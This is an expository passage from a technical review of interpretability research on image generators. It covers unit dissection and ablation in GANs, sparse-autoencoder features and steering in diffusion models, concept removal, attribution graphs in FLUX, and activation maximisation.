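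Scores for rare objects are also less certain. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives a bound on the error in IoU that depends on the number of samples in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,825 candidate concepts, as in the 2020 paper, and one yes-or-no result per image, about 2,200 such images are enough to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Pixels provide more data per image, but neighbouring pixels aren't independent.

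In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. What units matched depended on their layer. In a living-room generator, almost no units in layer 1 matched objects, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and those from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In layer 5 of a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues counted 19 units that matched whole objects, 41 that matched parts, 6 that matched colours and 1 that matched a material.

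In a generator of kitchen images, one unit was a good match for windows. A threshold on its highest value predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator could also draw large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can probably draw them too.

### Switching units off and on

A unit can match an object without helping to generate it. To find out which units do help, Bau and colleagues changed the units' values partway through the generator, then ran the remaining layers to produce the image.

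To ablate a set of units, they set its values to 0. To insert the units, they set them to their average values at places where the object appears. Either change can apply to the whole grid or to chosen positions. The average causal effect is then

effect = (average object area with units inserted − average object area with units ablated) / normal average area

If trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, and cover 18% with the units inserted and 4% with them ablated, the effect is (18 − 4) / 10 = 1.4.

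Switching a unit in a GAN gives a cleaner comparison than clamping a unit in an RBM. The same random numbers produce the image with and without the change, so one can compare the two images pixel by pixel. The other units in the layer also keep their values, unlike h2 in the four-pixel RBM, because information flows only forwards.

Because objects usually depended on several units, Bau and colleagues looked for sets of 20. There are about 4 × 10^35 ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try, so they gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to ablate or insert it. Starting from each unit's IoU, they adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then selected the 20 units with the largest numbers.

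### Trees, chairs and doors

In a church generator, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 fourth-layer units with the highest IoU for trees. Over 10,000 images, the area of trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed the same. These units help to draw trees, although the generator still drew nearly half of the tree area without them.

Where a tree had covered part of a building, the new image showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. The later layers might instead generate a plausible wall once the tree signal is gone. Checking whether building units were already active behind the tree would help decide between these explanations.

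Some objects were harder to remove than others. In a conference-room generator, ablating a set of 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects, but ablating the sets for tables and chairs only made them smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms. But ablating too few units could also explain these results. In their living-room generator, 65 fourth-layer units matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave most of them working. Repeating the test with larger sets of chair units would show whether 20 was too few.

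The clearest evidence that a unit's effect depends on its surroundings came from doors. Bau and colleagues inserted the same 20 door units at single positions in church images. On a building, a door appeared with a size, orientation and material that suited the wall. Where there was already a door, it could become larger. In the sky or on a tree, usually nothing appeared. The 2020 paper repeats the test at every position in 10,000 images and finds the same pattern. Existing windows were among the easiest places to add a door.

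Bau and colleagues measured how much inserting a door changed each later layer, to see what happened to the failed doors. The change grew until layer 12 and was larger on buildings than near trees or sky. So later layers largely suppress a door that doesn't fit, but the researchers could not explain how.

The matching step shows only that these units are active where there are doors. Switching them on shows that they also help to produce doors, but only in suitable places. A single picture of a door could not show this, because the same activation values produce different doors in different places.

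A unit can also match a concept without having any particular effect on the image. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), researchers set 140 channels of a denoising network that were sensitive to a visual illusion to zero. The image changed no more than when they zeroed 140 random channels. Tripling the activity of the illusion-sensitive channels had no consistent effect either.

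### Removing units that cause artefacts

Some units were most active in images with visible flaws, or artefacts. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of 512 units, and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units whose images had obvious artefacts. They then ablated those 20 units and generated the images again.

They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using features from an image-recognition network; a lower score is better. Ablating the artefact units reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images with random units ablated. The random units serve as a matched control. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues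 that any causal claim based on ablation needs one.

The FID figures come from 10,000 images chosen because they strongly activated the artefact units. They show that the repair works on flawed images, but the average improvement over all the generator's images would be smaller.

Bau and colleagues also found artefact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and calculated their FID. Ablating the 20 units with the worst scores gave an FID of 27.6, almost as good as ablating units chosen by hand, although only ten units were in both sets.

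Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found problems with this automatic method. One church unit had the fifth-worst score among 512 units, but the images that activated it looked natural. Several units could also share one artefact, so ablating 20 units might miss some of them, while ablating more damaged the rest of the image.

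Their alternative was to label 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed and train a classifier on them. A map of the regions behind the classifier's decision showed roughly where each flaw was, and they scored every unit by its IoU with those regions. They then multiplied the activity of the worst 20% of units in each early layer by 0.9 × (1 − score), instead of setting it to zero. A unit with a score of 0.5 would keep 45% of its activity. The table gives the FID for 1,000 flawed images from each of three generators.

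| Treatment | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Ablate random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ablate units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Ablate units that overlap most with flaws | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Scale units down in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

For faces, the 2018 automatic method made the images worse, and even the best method improved them only slightly. Human raters judged that about half of the corrected images in each set no longer had artefacts. The correction sometimes removed a person's glasses along with the flaw, so units that overlap with artefacts can also have other uses.

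### Objects that the segmenter can't name

The matching step can only find concepts that the segmentation network has labels for. To check how much this matters, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the regions where each of 512 living-room units was most active. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation network gave 154 of these units a confident label, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. The other 47 units received no confident label, including one that was consistently active on white bars at the top and bottom of the image, for which the network has no label.

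People can mislabel units too. They called one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but across 1,000 images it was more often active on ceilings.

The segmenter also makes mistakes, particularly on unrealistic images. In an older bedroom GAN, it matched units to sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues fixed this by leaving out units whose top images had a poor FID. A deeper problem is that the same segmenter helps to choose the units and then measures the effect of switching them. If a change only makes the segmenter miss an object that is still there, it could therefore count as removing the object. Human raters or a second segmenter would check the results independently.

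A later method, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), compares units in GANs with units in image-recognition networks, without using labels. The researchers generated 1,600 images, ran the recognition networks on them, and calculated the correlation between every pair of units across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. This typically gave around 50 shared concepts, including contours and shading as well as objects. To visualise a concept, they searched for random inputs to the GAN that reproduced the unit's activation map. Starting the search from different points gave different images, which showed that one unit represented the colour red rather than hats.

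Matching units across networks may also help to find units with a clearer meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that matched units in language and image-recognition models tend to respond to one coherent concept, while unmatched units respond to more of a mixture.

### Redundant units and unusual activations

If two units can each produce the same tree, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so one might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, address this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. They remove units in many random orders and average the change caused by removing each one. Whichever of the two units is removed second gets all the credit for the tree, so each gets half on average.

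Dixit and colleagues applied this method to all 1,987 filters of a small GAN that generates faces, calculating each filter's contribution to every pixel of 32 faces. They then grouped filters with similar contributions and ablated whole groups. Without the "teeth" group, a broad smile became a smile with closed lips. Without the "brown hair" group, the person became blond. When they removed the eye and teeth groups together, dark patches appeared around the eyes. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each effect occurs. Dixit and colleagues point out that the method measures what a unit contributes but doesn't explain how.

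The dark patches could mean that the generator can't produce eyes without those units, or that ablation put it in a state it never normally reaches. Zero isn't a neutral value for every unit. If a unit is usually at 0.3 where there are no trees, setting it to 0 does more than remove a tree. When Tousi and colleagues ablated random units, the images got worse in all three generators, which suggests that zeroing can itself do damage. In a 2018 experiment, however, ablating 20 random units left the FID unchanged.

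Insertion is safer in this respect because it sets the units to values they have where the object appears, although all 20 might rarely take those values together. Ablation could use the units' average values in places without the object. Scaling units down, as Tousi and colleagues do, is another compromise.

### StyleSpace and later work

Style-based generators offered a gentler way to change a unit. StyleGAN2 turns its random input into an intermediate code, which each layer converts into style parameters. There is one parameter per channel, and it scales that channel up or down. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) studied the effect of changing a single style parameter. A generator of 1024 by 1024 images has 9,088 style parameters, of which 6,048 control hidden channels and the rest affect the conversion to colour.

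They also changed the matching step to measure how much a small change in a channel's style parameter would change each part of the image, rather than where the channel is active. They marked the most affected pixels, as many as the labelled region contains, and measured the overlap between the two areas. This avoids the main weakness of an ordinary match, since a channel that is active on hair but does not affect it would not score well for hair. Because the marked area is always the same size as the labelled region, the score shows where a channel acts but not how strongly.

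In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels (31%) consistently affected one kind of region across 1,000 images, most often clothes or hair. The figure was 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. Many controls were very specific. For example, different channels changed whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

To find channels that control a named attribute, Wu and colleagues looked for style parameters with unusual values in images with that attribute, then tested the top 30 by hand. They found at least one such channel for 16 of 26 attributes, and exactly one for grey hair. They found none for the other ten, including "young" and "chubby", which tend to involve several changes at once.

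This is good evidence that a single channel can control a recognisable property, whereas *GAN Dissection* used sets of 20 units. The two generators have different designs, and a style parameter scales a channel over the whole image, so the result doesn't show that the earlier experiments used too many units. Wu and colleagues also judged by eye which changes were meaningful.

Research on GAN units continued on a small scale in 2025 and 2026. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) traces paths of influence through both networks of a GAN to find and correct bias during training. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) applies unit-level interventions to another kind of generator, as Bau and colleagues had suggested. But according to *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits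 in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), most research of this kind still studies networks that classify or predict.

Many researchers have also stopped treating single units as the natural thing to study. A pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used an automated rater to score, from 1 to 4, how clearly the pictures for each of 100 random neurons showed one concept. The average was 2.24, and only 28% of the neurons counted as successes. Features from a sparse autoencoder did substantially better, and researchers can switch those on inside a generator too.

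## Switching on features inside diffusion models

Bau and colleagues switched channels on and off in a GAN. Researchers can do much the same in a diffusion model, but a single channel there rarely represents just one thing, so many switch the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead.

### Why single channels mix concepts

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) attributes the mixing to superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has channels if each concept is a pattern across several channels instead of having its own channel.

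Suppose a layer has two channels and has to represent three concepts. It could use the direction (1, 0) for stripes, (−0.6, 0.8) for beards and (−0.6, −0.8) for glass. Neither channel would then correspond to a single concept. Channel 1 goes up for stripes and down for both beards and glass, so someone who raised it would add stripes and remove beards, and would probably call the channel polysemantic.

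The directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other when several concepts are present at once. This works if only a few concepts are present in any one place. More channels make room for far more directions. Surkov and colleagues cite a formula by which 1,280 channels can hold at least 1.8 million directions, with every pair at least 72 degrees apart.

### How an SAE learns its directions

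An SAE has to find the directions from the activations alone, without labels. For an activation h, the encoder gives the feature values f and the decoder gives the approximation h′:

f = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (h − b) + c))

h′ = W_dec f + b

TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖h − h′‖², the squared distance between the activation and its approximation.

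This example uses the three directions above, with b and c at zero, k = 1, and an encoder that measures how far the activation points along each direction. For h = (−1.2, 1.4), the encoder gives −1.2 for stripes, 1.84 for beards and −0.4 for glass. TopK keeps only the beard value, and the decoder returns 1.84 × (−0.6, 0.8), or about (−1.10, 1.47). The loss is 0.0144, which is 0.4% of the activation's squared length. Training then turns the beard direction slightly towards this activation, and repeats the process for millions of other activations.

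The same SAE does badly when a beard and glass are both present at strength 1. The activation is then (−1.2, 0), the encoder gives 0.72 for each, and keeping only one of them loses 64% of the squared length. With k = 2 the loss falls to 8%. The remaining loss occurs because the two directions overlap, which makes each value 0.72 instead of 1.

Some features never enter the top k, so they never learn anything. To revive them, Surkov and colleagues add a second term to the loss that trains features that have stayed at zero for 10 million examples to reconstruct the activation too. Neither term depends on whether people can name the resulting features, so that has to be checked afterwards.

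### Features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its denoising network is a U-net, which shrinks the image code to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. The text prompt enters through 11 transformer blocks in this network. The researchers disabled each block in turn and chose the four with the largest effects on the images. In order of processing, these are down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

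Each block had its own sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on what the block adds to its input. The blocks work on a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 channels. A set of 1.5 million images, each generated in one step, provided 384 million activations per block, and each SAE learned 5,120 features. All grid positions share the same features, so every feature has a 16 by 16 map of values for each image.

They displayed a feature in four ways:

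1. They enlarged its map and laid it over the image as a heatmap.
2. They ranked images by the feature's average value and showed examples from the top 5% of those that activate it. (One can also optimise an image for the feature instead of collecting examples.)
3. They increased or decreased the feature wherever it was already active, and generated the image again.
4. They gave the network an empty prompt, removed all the block's other features and switched this one on everywhere.

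The first two displays concern what turns the feature on, and the last two what it adds.

For a prompt that asked for a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the displays often agreed. For example, one down.2.1 feature was active on strings of lights in the background, and reducing its activity removed them. But another feature was active on the sloth's suit, while its top images showed costumed characters at festive events, so the heatmap alone would have suggested too narrow a meaning. In up.0.0, features for suit buttons and collars had clear top images, but switching them on with an empty prompt produced abstract pictures that didn't match the other displays. Surkov and colleagues think these features need suitable activity in other blocks. Similarly, Bau and colleagues could add doors to a wall but not to the sky.

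The "turned off" images need careful interpretation because they reverse the feature. The method adds β times the feature's current value, so β = −1 would switch it off, but the published examples use β = −6, which leaves the feature at −5 times its normal value. If the lights disappear, the feature may have been producing them, or its opposite may suppress them.

### Differences between the blocks

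Surkov and colleagues measured how similar each feature's top images are using CLIP, a network that gives similar codes to images with similar content. They took ten of each feature's top images and averaged the CLIP similarity over all pairs. This average is 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. They also suppressed features with β = −10 and measured how much the colours changed inside and outside the area where each feature was active, on a scale from 0 to 765.

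| Block | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, single neurons | Change inside active area | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 125 | 27 |

(The paper's own table heads the last two columns the other way round, but its text agrees with the order here.)

SAE features do better than neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0. Features in down.2.1 change the whole image, while those in the two "up" blocks mostly change the areas where they are active. Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 sets the composition, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. They are less sure about mid.0. Some of its features respond to positions, such as the left border of the main object, and changing them has little visible effect.

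For down.2.1 they also used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to caption each feature from its top images. The captions matched the empty-prompt images almost as well as the top images (scores of 0.19 and 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random pairs). GPT-4o was not given the empty-prompt images, so this is good evidence that many features add to an image roughly the same content that activates them.

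The captions were less reliable for predicting when a feature would be active. For each caption, the researchers took the 100 most similar prompts and generated the images. On average, the feature was active somewhere in only 60% of these images, compared with 6% for random prompts. Some captions were probably imprecise, and generated images don't always match their prompts. But a feature whose top images all show sneakers may still be inactive in many other images of sneakers.

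A larger test, RIEBench, moves features between images. The researchers generate two images from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny. They find the features that are stronger in the pig than in the bunny, add them to the bunny's activations, and subtract the bunny's own features. They then measure how close the result is to the pig prompt and how far it has moved from the original image. Over nine kinds of edit and 296 hand-checked examples, SAE features gave a better trade-off than neurons for every kind except deleting objects, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere.

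Transferring SAE features also worked better than transferring the whole activation at once, although that simpler method was very effective too. The two operations are nearly the same when enough features are transferred together, but an SAE makes it possible to transfer only part of the difference.

The most useful features for changing colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and those for most other edits came from up.0.0. The test rarely selected features from down.2.1, despite their strong effects elsewhere. This may be because both images start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions are already similar and composition features hardly differ between them.

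### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's approximation is never perfect. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Surkov and colleagues also replaced each block's output with the SAE's approximation and measured how much the image changed using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. These are the results for k = 10.

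| Block | Explained variance, 640 features | Explained variance, 5,120 features | LPIPS, 5,120 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 62.8% | 73.7% | 0.26 |
| mid.0 | 51.5% | 58.8% | 0.16 |
| up.0.0 | 52.5% | 64.2% | 0.16 |
| up.0.1 | 58.7% | 67.1% | 0.15 |

The reconstruction for down.2.1 explains the most variance but also damages the image most. A small error in a block that controls composition apparently affects the image more than a large error in mid.0. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to how much of a block's function the features capture.

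Surkov and colleagues keep this error out of their experiments by adding a feature's direction to the original activation instead of editing the SAE's approximation. This makes the steering results cleaner, but the part of the activation that no feature describes still affects every image.

The explained variance also keeps rising with more features or a larger k, so no particular number of features makes the list complete. Their later experiments use k = 160. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of Stable Diffusion v1.4, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi found features that are active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the image shows. They suspect that, because k is fixed, the SAE uses these features to make up the number when there are fewer than k meaningful ones.

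Surkov and colleagues did not test whether a second SAE, trained from a different random start, would find the same features in an image generator. They mention preliminary evidence from language models that it largely would.

### How features change during denoising

Tinaz and colleagues compared the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process, training a separate SAE with 5,120 features for each. They labelled a feature with an object if the feature's active area overlapped the object in finished images with an IoU above 0.5, much like the matching step in *GAN Dissection*.

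They then used these labels to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. Activations from the first step gave an average IoU of about 0.26, although the network's estimate of the finished image showed nothing recognisable at that point. By the middle of the process, the predictions had stopped improving much. The first-step result suggests that the layout starts to form almost immediately, although an IoU of 0.26 is a rough match and some of the overlap might come from objects having usual positions.

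Steering gives stronger evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to place each of ten objects, including a dog and a book, in a chosen quarter of the image by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. They also added style features, such as one for a cartoon look, across the whole image.

| Stage | Object in chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Image closer to target style | Overall change (LPIPS) |
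|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Steering features early in the diffusion process changes the image's layout, steering in the middle changes its style, and steering at the end changes only small textures. In one middle-stage example, an attempt to move a book to a chosen quarter of the image left the book in place and turned a teacup in that quarter into a book.

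The comparison isn't quite fair, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. A higher setting might have had more effect in the middle, although 400 already distorted the image. The style column also counts any increase in similarity as a success, however small. The average increase was about three times as large in the middle as at the other stages, and this is better evidence than the percentages.

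Tinaz and colleagues used a separate SAE for each stage, so they couldn't follow one feature through time and had to match features by the similarity of their labels. Surkov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on one-step SDXL Turbo still explained much of the variance when the original Stable Diffusion XL ran for 20 steps. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little between steps.

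Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a single SAE on whole sequences of activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded at six points during generation. Because most of an activation can be predicted from the previous one, the method subtracts a linear prediction so that the SAE works mainly on what is new at each point. In 59% of the features, at least 60% of the squared change happened in a single transition, compared with 37% without the subtraction. When they switched the prompt partway through generation, the few features that changed most showed when the switch had happened. The subtraction makes reconstruction of the original activations worse, lowering explained variance from 0.58 to 0.47.

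### Removing a style or an object

Adding a feature shows that it can produce something, but researchers have to remove it to find out whether the network depends on it. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) removed features to stop Stable Diffusion v1.5 from generating particular styles and objects.

They used a version of the model fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects, and trained two SAEs with 20,480 features each on activations from all 50 denoising steps. One SAE covered the block that most affected style and the other the block that most affected objects. Each feature then got a score for each concept c:

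score = (feature's share of total activity in images with c) − (its share in images without c)

Few features scored well above zero. Cywiński and Deja selected one feature at each step for a style, and about two on average for an object.

The tests used classifiers for the 50 styles and 20 objects. After a style was removed, the classifiers no longer recognised it in 96.8% of the images that should have shown it. They still recognised other styles in 98.7% of images and objects in 98.1%. These results gave the method the best average among ten methods, most of which retrain the model. Removing objects was less successful. It worked in 84.2% of images, while recognition of other objects fell to 90.1% and of styles to 76.8%. The method ranked second for object removal, well behind the leader.

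It is impressive that one feature out of 20,480 can control a whole style. But "removal" again does more than switch the feature off. Where the feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies its value by a negative number. This multiplier is −1 for every style, but for objects it ranges from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats. Removing some objects apparently required strongly reversing the feature's value, so this doesn't show that the cat features alone produced the cats.

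The threshold also helps protect other images. If a cat feature is rarely active in pictures of boats, the method rarely changes them. The high scores for unrelated images therefore partly reflect where the feature is active, not only how precise its effect is.

The results also depend on the SAE's training data, which included every style in the main test. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, removal worked for 99.8% of images in those styles but 51.0% in the others. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also argues that, without labels in training, an SAE may spread one concept over several features. In that case, removing the top one or two features would leave part of the concept behind.

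A simple classifier could identify the object in an image from the values of the selected features, but it also did much better than chance with the same number of randomly chosen features. Being able to identify a concept from a feature's values is therefore weak evidence that the feature represents that concept.

### Diffusion transformers

Many newer generators replace the U-net with a diffusion transformer, which treats the image code as a sequence of patches. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE with 12,288 features on one layer of FLUX.1 schnell, a large diffusion transformer, and could add features to its images. To get good results, they had to add each feature's direction at that layer and every later one, and they show only examples.

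In a much larger comparison, *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the sparsity rule and how they prepared the activations. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. Of the features they sampled from it, just 0.5% were active in at least 64 images, the minimum they required before trying to interpret a feature. Subtracting the average activation before training usually brought more features into use. The number of features one can study therefore depends heavily on technical choices, and a nearly perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of features.

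To find a feature for "red dress" without writing captions, Xu and colleagues cut out the 64 image patches that most activate each feature and encoded them with SigLIP 2, a CLIP-like network that encodes both images and text. They then picked the feature whose patches best matched the words. This often found a feature for dresses in general, so they also tried subtracting the code for "dress" from the code for "red dress". That raised the average effect by 40% on SANA-Sprint but only 11% on Nitro.

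They tested the chosen features on 1,000 edits, adding each feature's direction only inside the object to be changed. For comparison, they computed a direction from the full difference between the activations for the original and edited prompts. With the best dictionaries, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of that direction's effect.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. SigLIP 2 selects the feature, picks the best steering strength for each image and scores the result, so an image could count as a success by scoring well with SigLIP 2 without clearly showing the intended concept. A second scoring network or human raters would help, as they would have for the segmenter in *GAN Dissection*.

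### Tracing influence with DifFRACT

All these methods study one feature at a time and don't show how earlier features produce it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces those connections in FLUX.1 schnell. In its first 19 blocks, this model keeps separate streams of activations for the text and the image. The streams exchange information through attention, which moves it between positions. Each stream then goes through its own small network, called an MLP.

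An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, so it can't show how one layer's features turn into the next layer's. Mazur and colleagues instead use transcoders, which have the same sparse design but predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained 32, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. In a comparison on three blocks, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs, or slightly more accurate, with the same number of active features.

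To explain one feature at one position and denoising step, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record everything.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the transcoder's error on this input.
3. Freeze the attention pattern and the scaling of activations at their recorded values. The target's input is now a simple sum over earlier features.
4. Calculate how much the target's input changes per unit of each earlier feature, and multiply by that feature's value. This is its contribution.
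5. Repeat for the most important contributors, then remove the weak connections.

For example, FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Suppose a text feature for "stop sign" has a value of 2 and raises the input of an image feature for red by 1.5 per unit. A text feature for "white" has a value of 3 and lowers that input by 0.4 per unit. These contributions of 3 and −1.2 add up to 1.8, so the sign still comes out red. Mazur and colleagues found this kind of conflict in the real graph.

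They tested such explanations by changing features and having annotators label the images without knowing which change had produced them. In one test on prompts with a baseball bat, suppressing features that were active on the words "baseball bat" replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. Suppressing related features from the graph, which were active on words such as "glove", did so in only 6.3% of images, but in 87.5% it left a bat-like shape that no longer looked like a baseball bat. Ranking features by their activity on the words "baseball bat" would have missed these related features.

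The most careful test used eight prompts with unusual colours and 30 images per prompt for each method. Every method except the baseline suppressed the red feature, and most also suppressed three other features, which they chose in different ways.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
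| Plus three most often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows isn't statistically significant. The graph's main advantage is that it destroys fewer objects. Nearly all of its failures came from the prompt for a blue strawberry, where it destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. The graph features had already worked on three of the eight prompts in an earlier test, which may have helped them. Choosing features that are active together gets much of the benefit without a graph. The graph did better than this alternative on both measures on two other models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, although a vision-language model was the only judge of those results.

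The graphs also support the account of early and late denoising. Across 20 target features in the image stream, the text stream's share of the contributions fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing a cat's text features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

The graphs leave out much of the computation. For image features, the features in a trimmed graph account for 46% of the target's input, and errors account for another 30%. Because attention is frozen, the graphs show where information moved but not why. They also stop before the last three double-stream blocks and the 38 blocks after them, which still shape the final image. Mazur and colleagues' search for examples was exploratory, covering about 2,000 features and about 150 graphs, so the case studies don't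 show how often a graph leads to a correct explanation.

### Graphs compared with confidence rules

A DifFRACT graph resembles the confidence rules that Tran and d'Avila Garcez extract from an RBM, since both describe a unit by its signed connections to other units. Written as a rule, the stop-sign example would be red ↔ stop sign ∧ ¬white. Like many confidence rules, it would express a weighted vote as a strict conjunction, which is inaccurate because "red" can be active even when "white" is.

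A confidence rule differs from a graph mainly in that it comes from the weights alone, so one rule covers every input. A graph describes one feature for one prompt at one step, and another prompt could give different connections. Because a graph uses the features' actual values, it shows which strong connections matter in that case and which have an inactive source. Before trimming, its contributions add up exactly to the target's input apart from a constant, with the transcoders' errors listed separately. In a stack of confidence rules, errors carry over from layer to layer without being shown.

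The constant acts like the bias in an RBM, and both methods leave it out of the explanation. The explanation therefore shows what raised or lowered a feature's activation, but not whether the feature was active.

Neither method shows what the units at the other end of the connections represent. Mazur and colleagues could label text features by the words that activate them, which is easier than interpreting pictures. For image features, they too had to rely on where the features are active.

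### Steering outside the normal range

Mazur and colleagues multiplied feature values by −15 to −80 in the tests above. This makes active features negative, which no image could do because ReLU keeps every feature at zero or above. The same applies to the negative multipliers in the other studies. The strength of 4,000 is even harder to interpret. Taken literally, the formula of Tinaz and colleagues multiplies 4,000 by the overall size of the feature values at each position, so the added direction would be thousands of times larger than anything the SAE normally produces there. They think large values were necessary because information can bypass the edited layer through other paths in the U-net.

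An extreme setting can still show that a direction is useful for controlling the image. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its normal value, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the image. Tests that match the number of features, as in the colour experiment, partly address this. A direct control experiment would add a random direction of the same size.

Xu and colleagues use a more informative scale, on which a strength of 1 is as large as a typical activation at that layer and step. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought the dress no closer to red but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the image.

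## Optimising an input for a feature in Stable Diffusion

Steering shows what a feature adds to an image. To find out what activates features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) uses activation maximisation, which searches for the input that activates a feature most strongly. Its version of the method is called latent visualization by optimization (LVO).

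*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) describes an older method that also combines this kind of search with an image generator, but uses the generator to visualise units in a separate network, which classifies photographs. In LVO, the features are inside the generator itself.

### Drawing a classifier's units with a generator

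When a search can change every pixel of a photograph freely, it usually ends in fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything. Nguyen and colleagues therefore searched only among images that a generator can produce. Their generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. It had learned to do this by reconstructing photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. The search finds

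y* = the code y that makes a(G(y)) − 0.005 ‖y‖ largest

where G(y) is the generated image and a is the activation of the chosen unit. The search changes only the code, and both networks stay fixed. The second term keeps the numbers in the code small. The researchers also limited each number to a range calculated from real images.

The results looked almost like photographs, so they might have shown what the generator draws well rather than what the unit responds to. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. For the first classifier, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them; for the second, they swapped the colour channels; and for the third, they blurred the images. Using the same generator, optimising inputs for the altered-class units produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and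 washed-out details.

They also looked into pictures that seemed wrong, such as one of a school bus off to one side. Only 2% of the school-bus training photographs showed the bus in a standard view. When they moved these photographs into a separate class and retrained the classifier, the picture for the new class showed a whole bus with wheels and windows.

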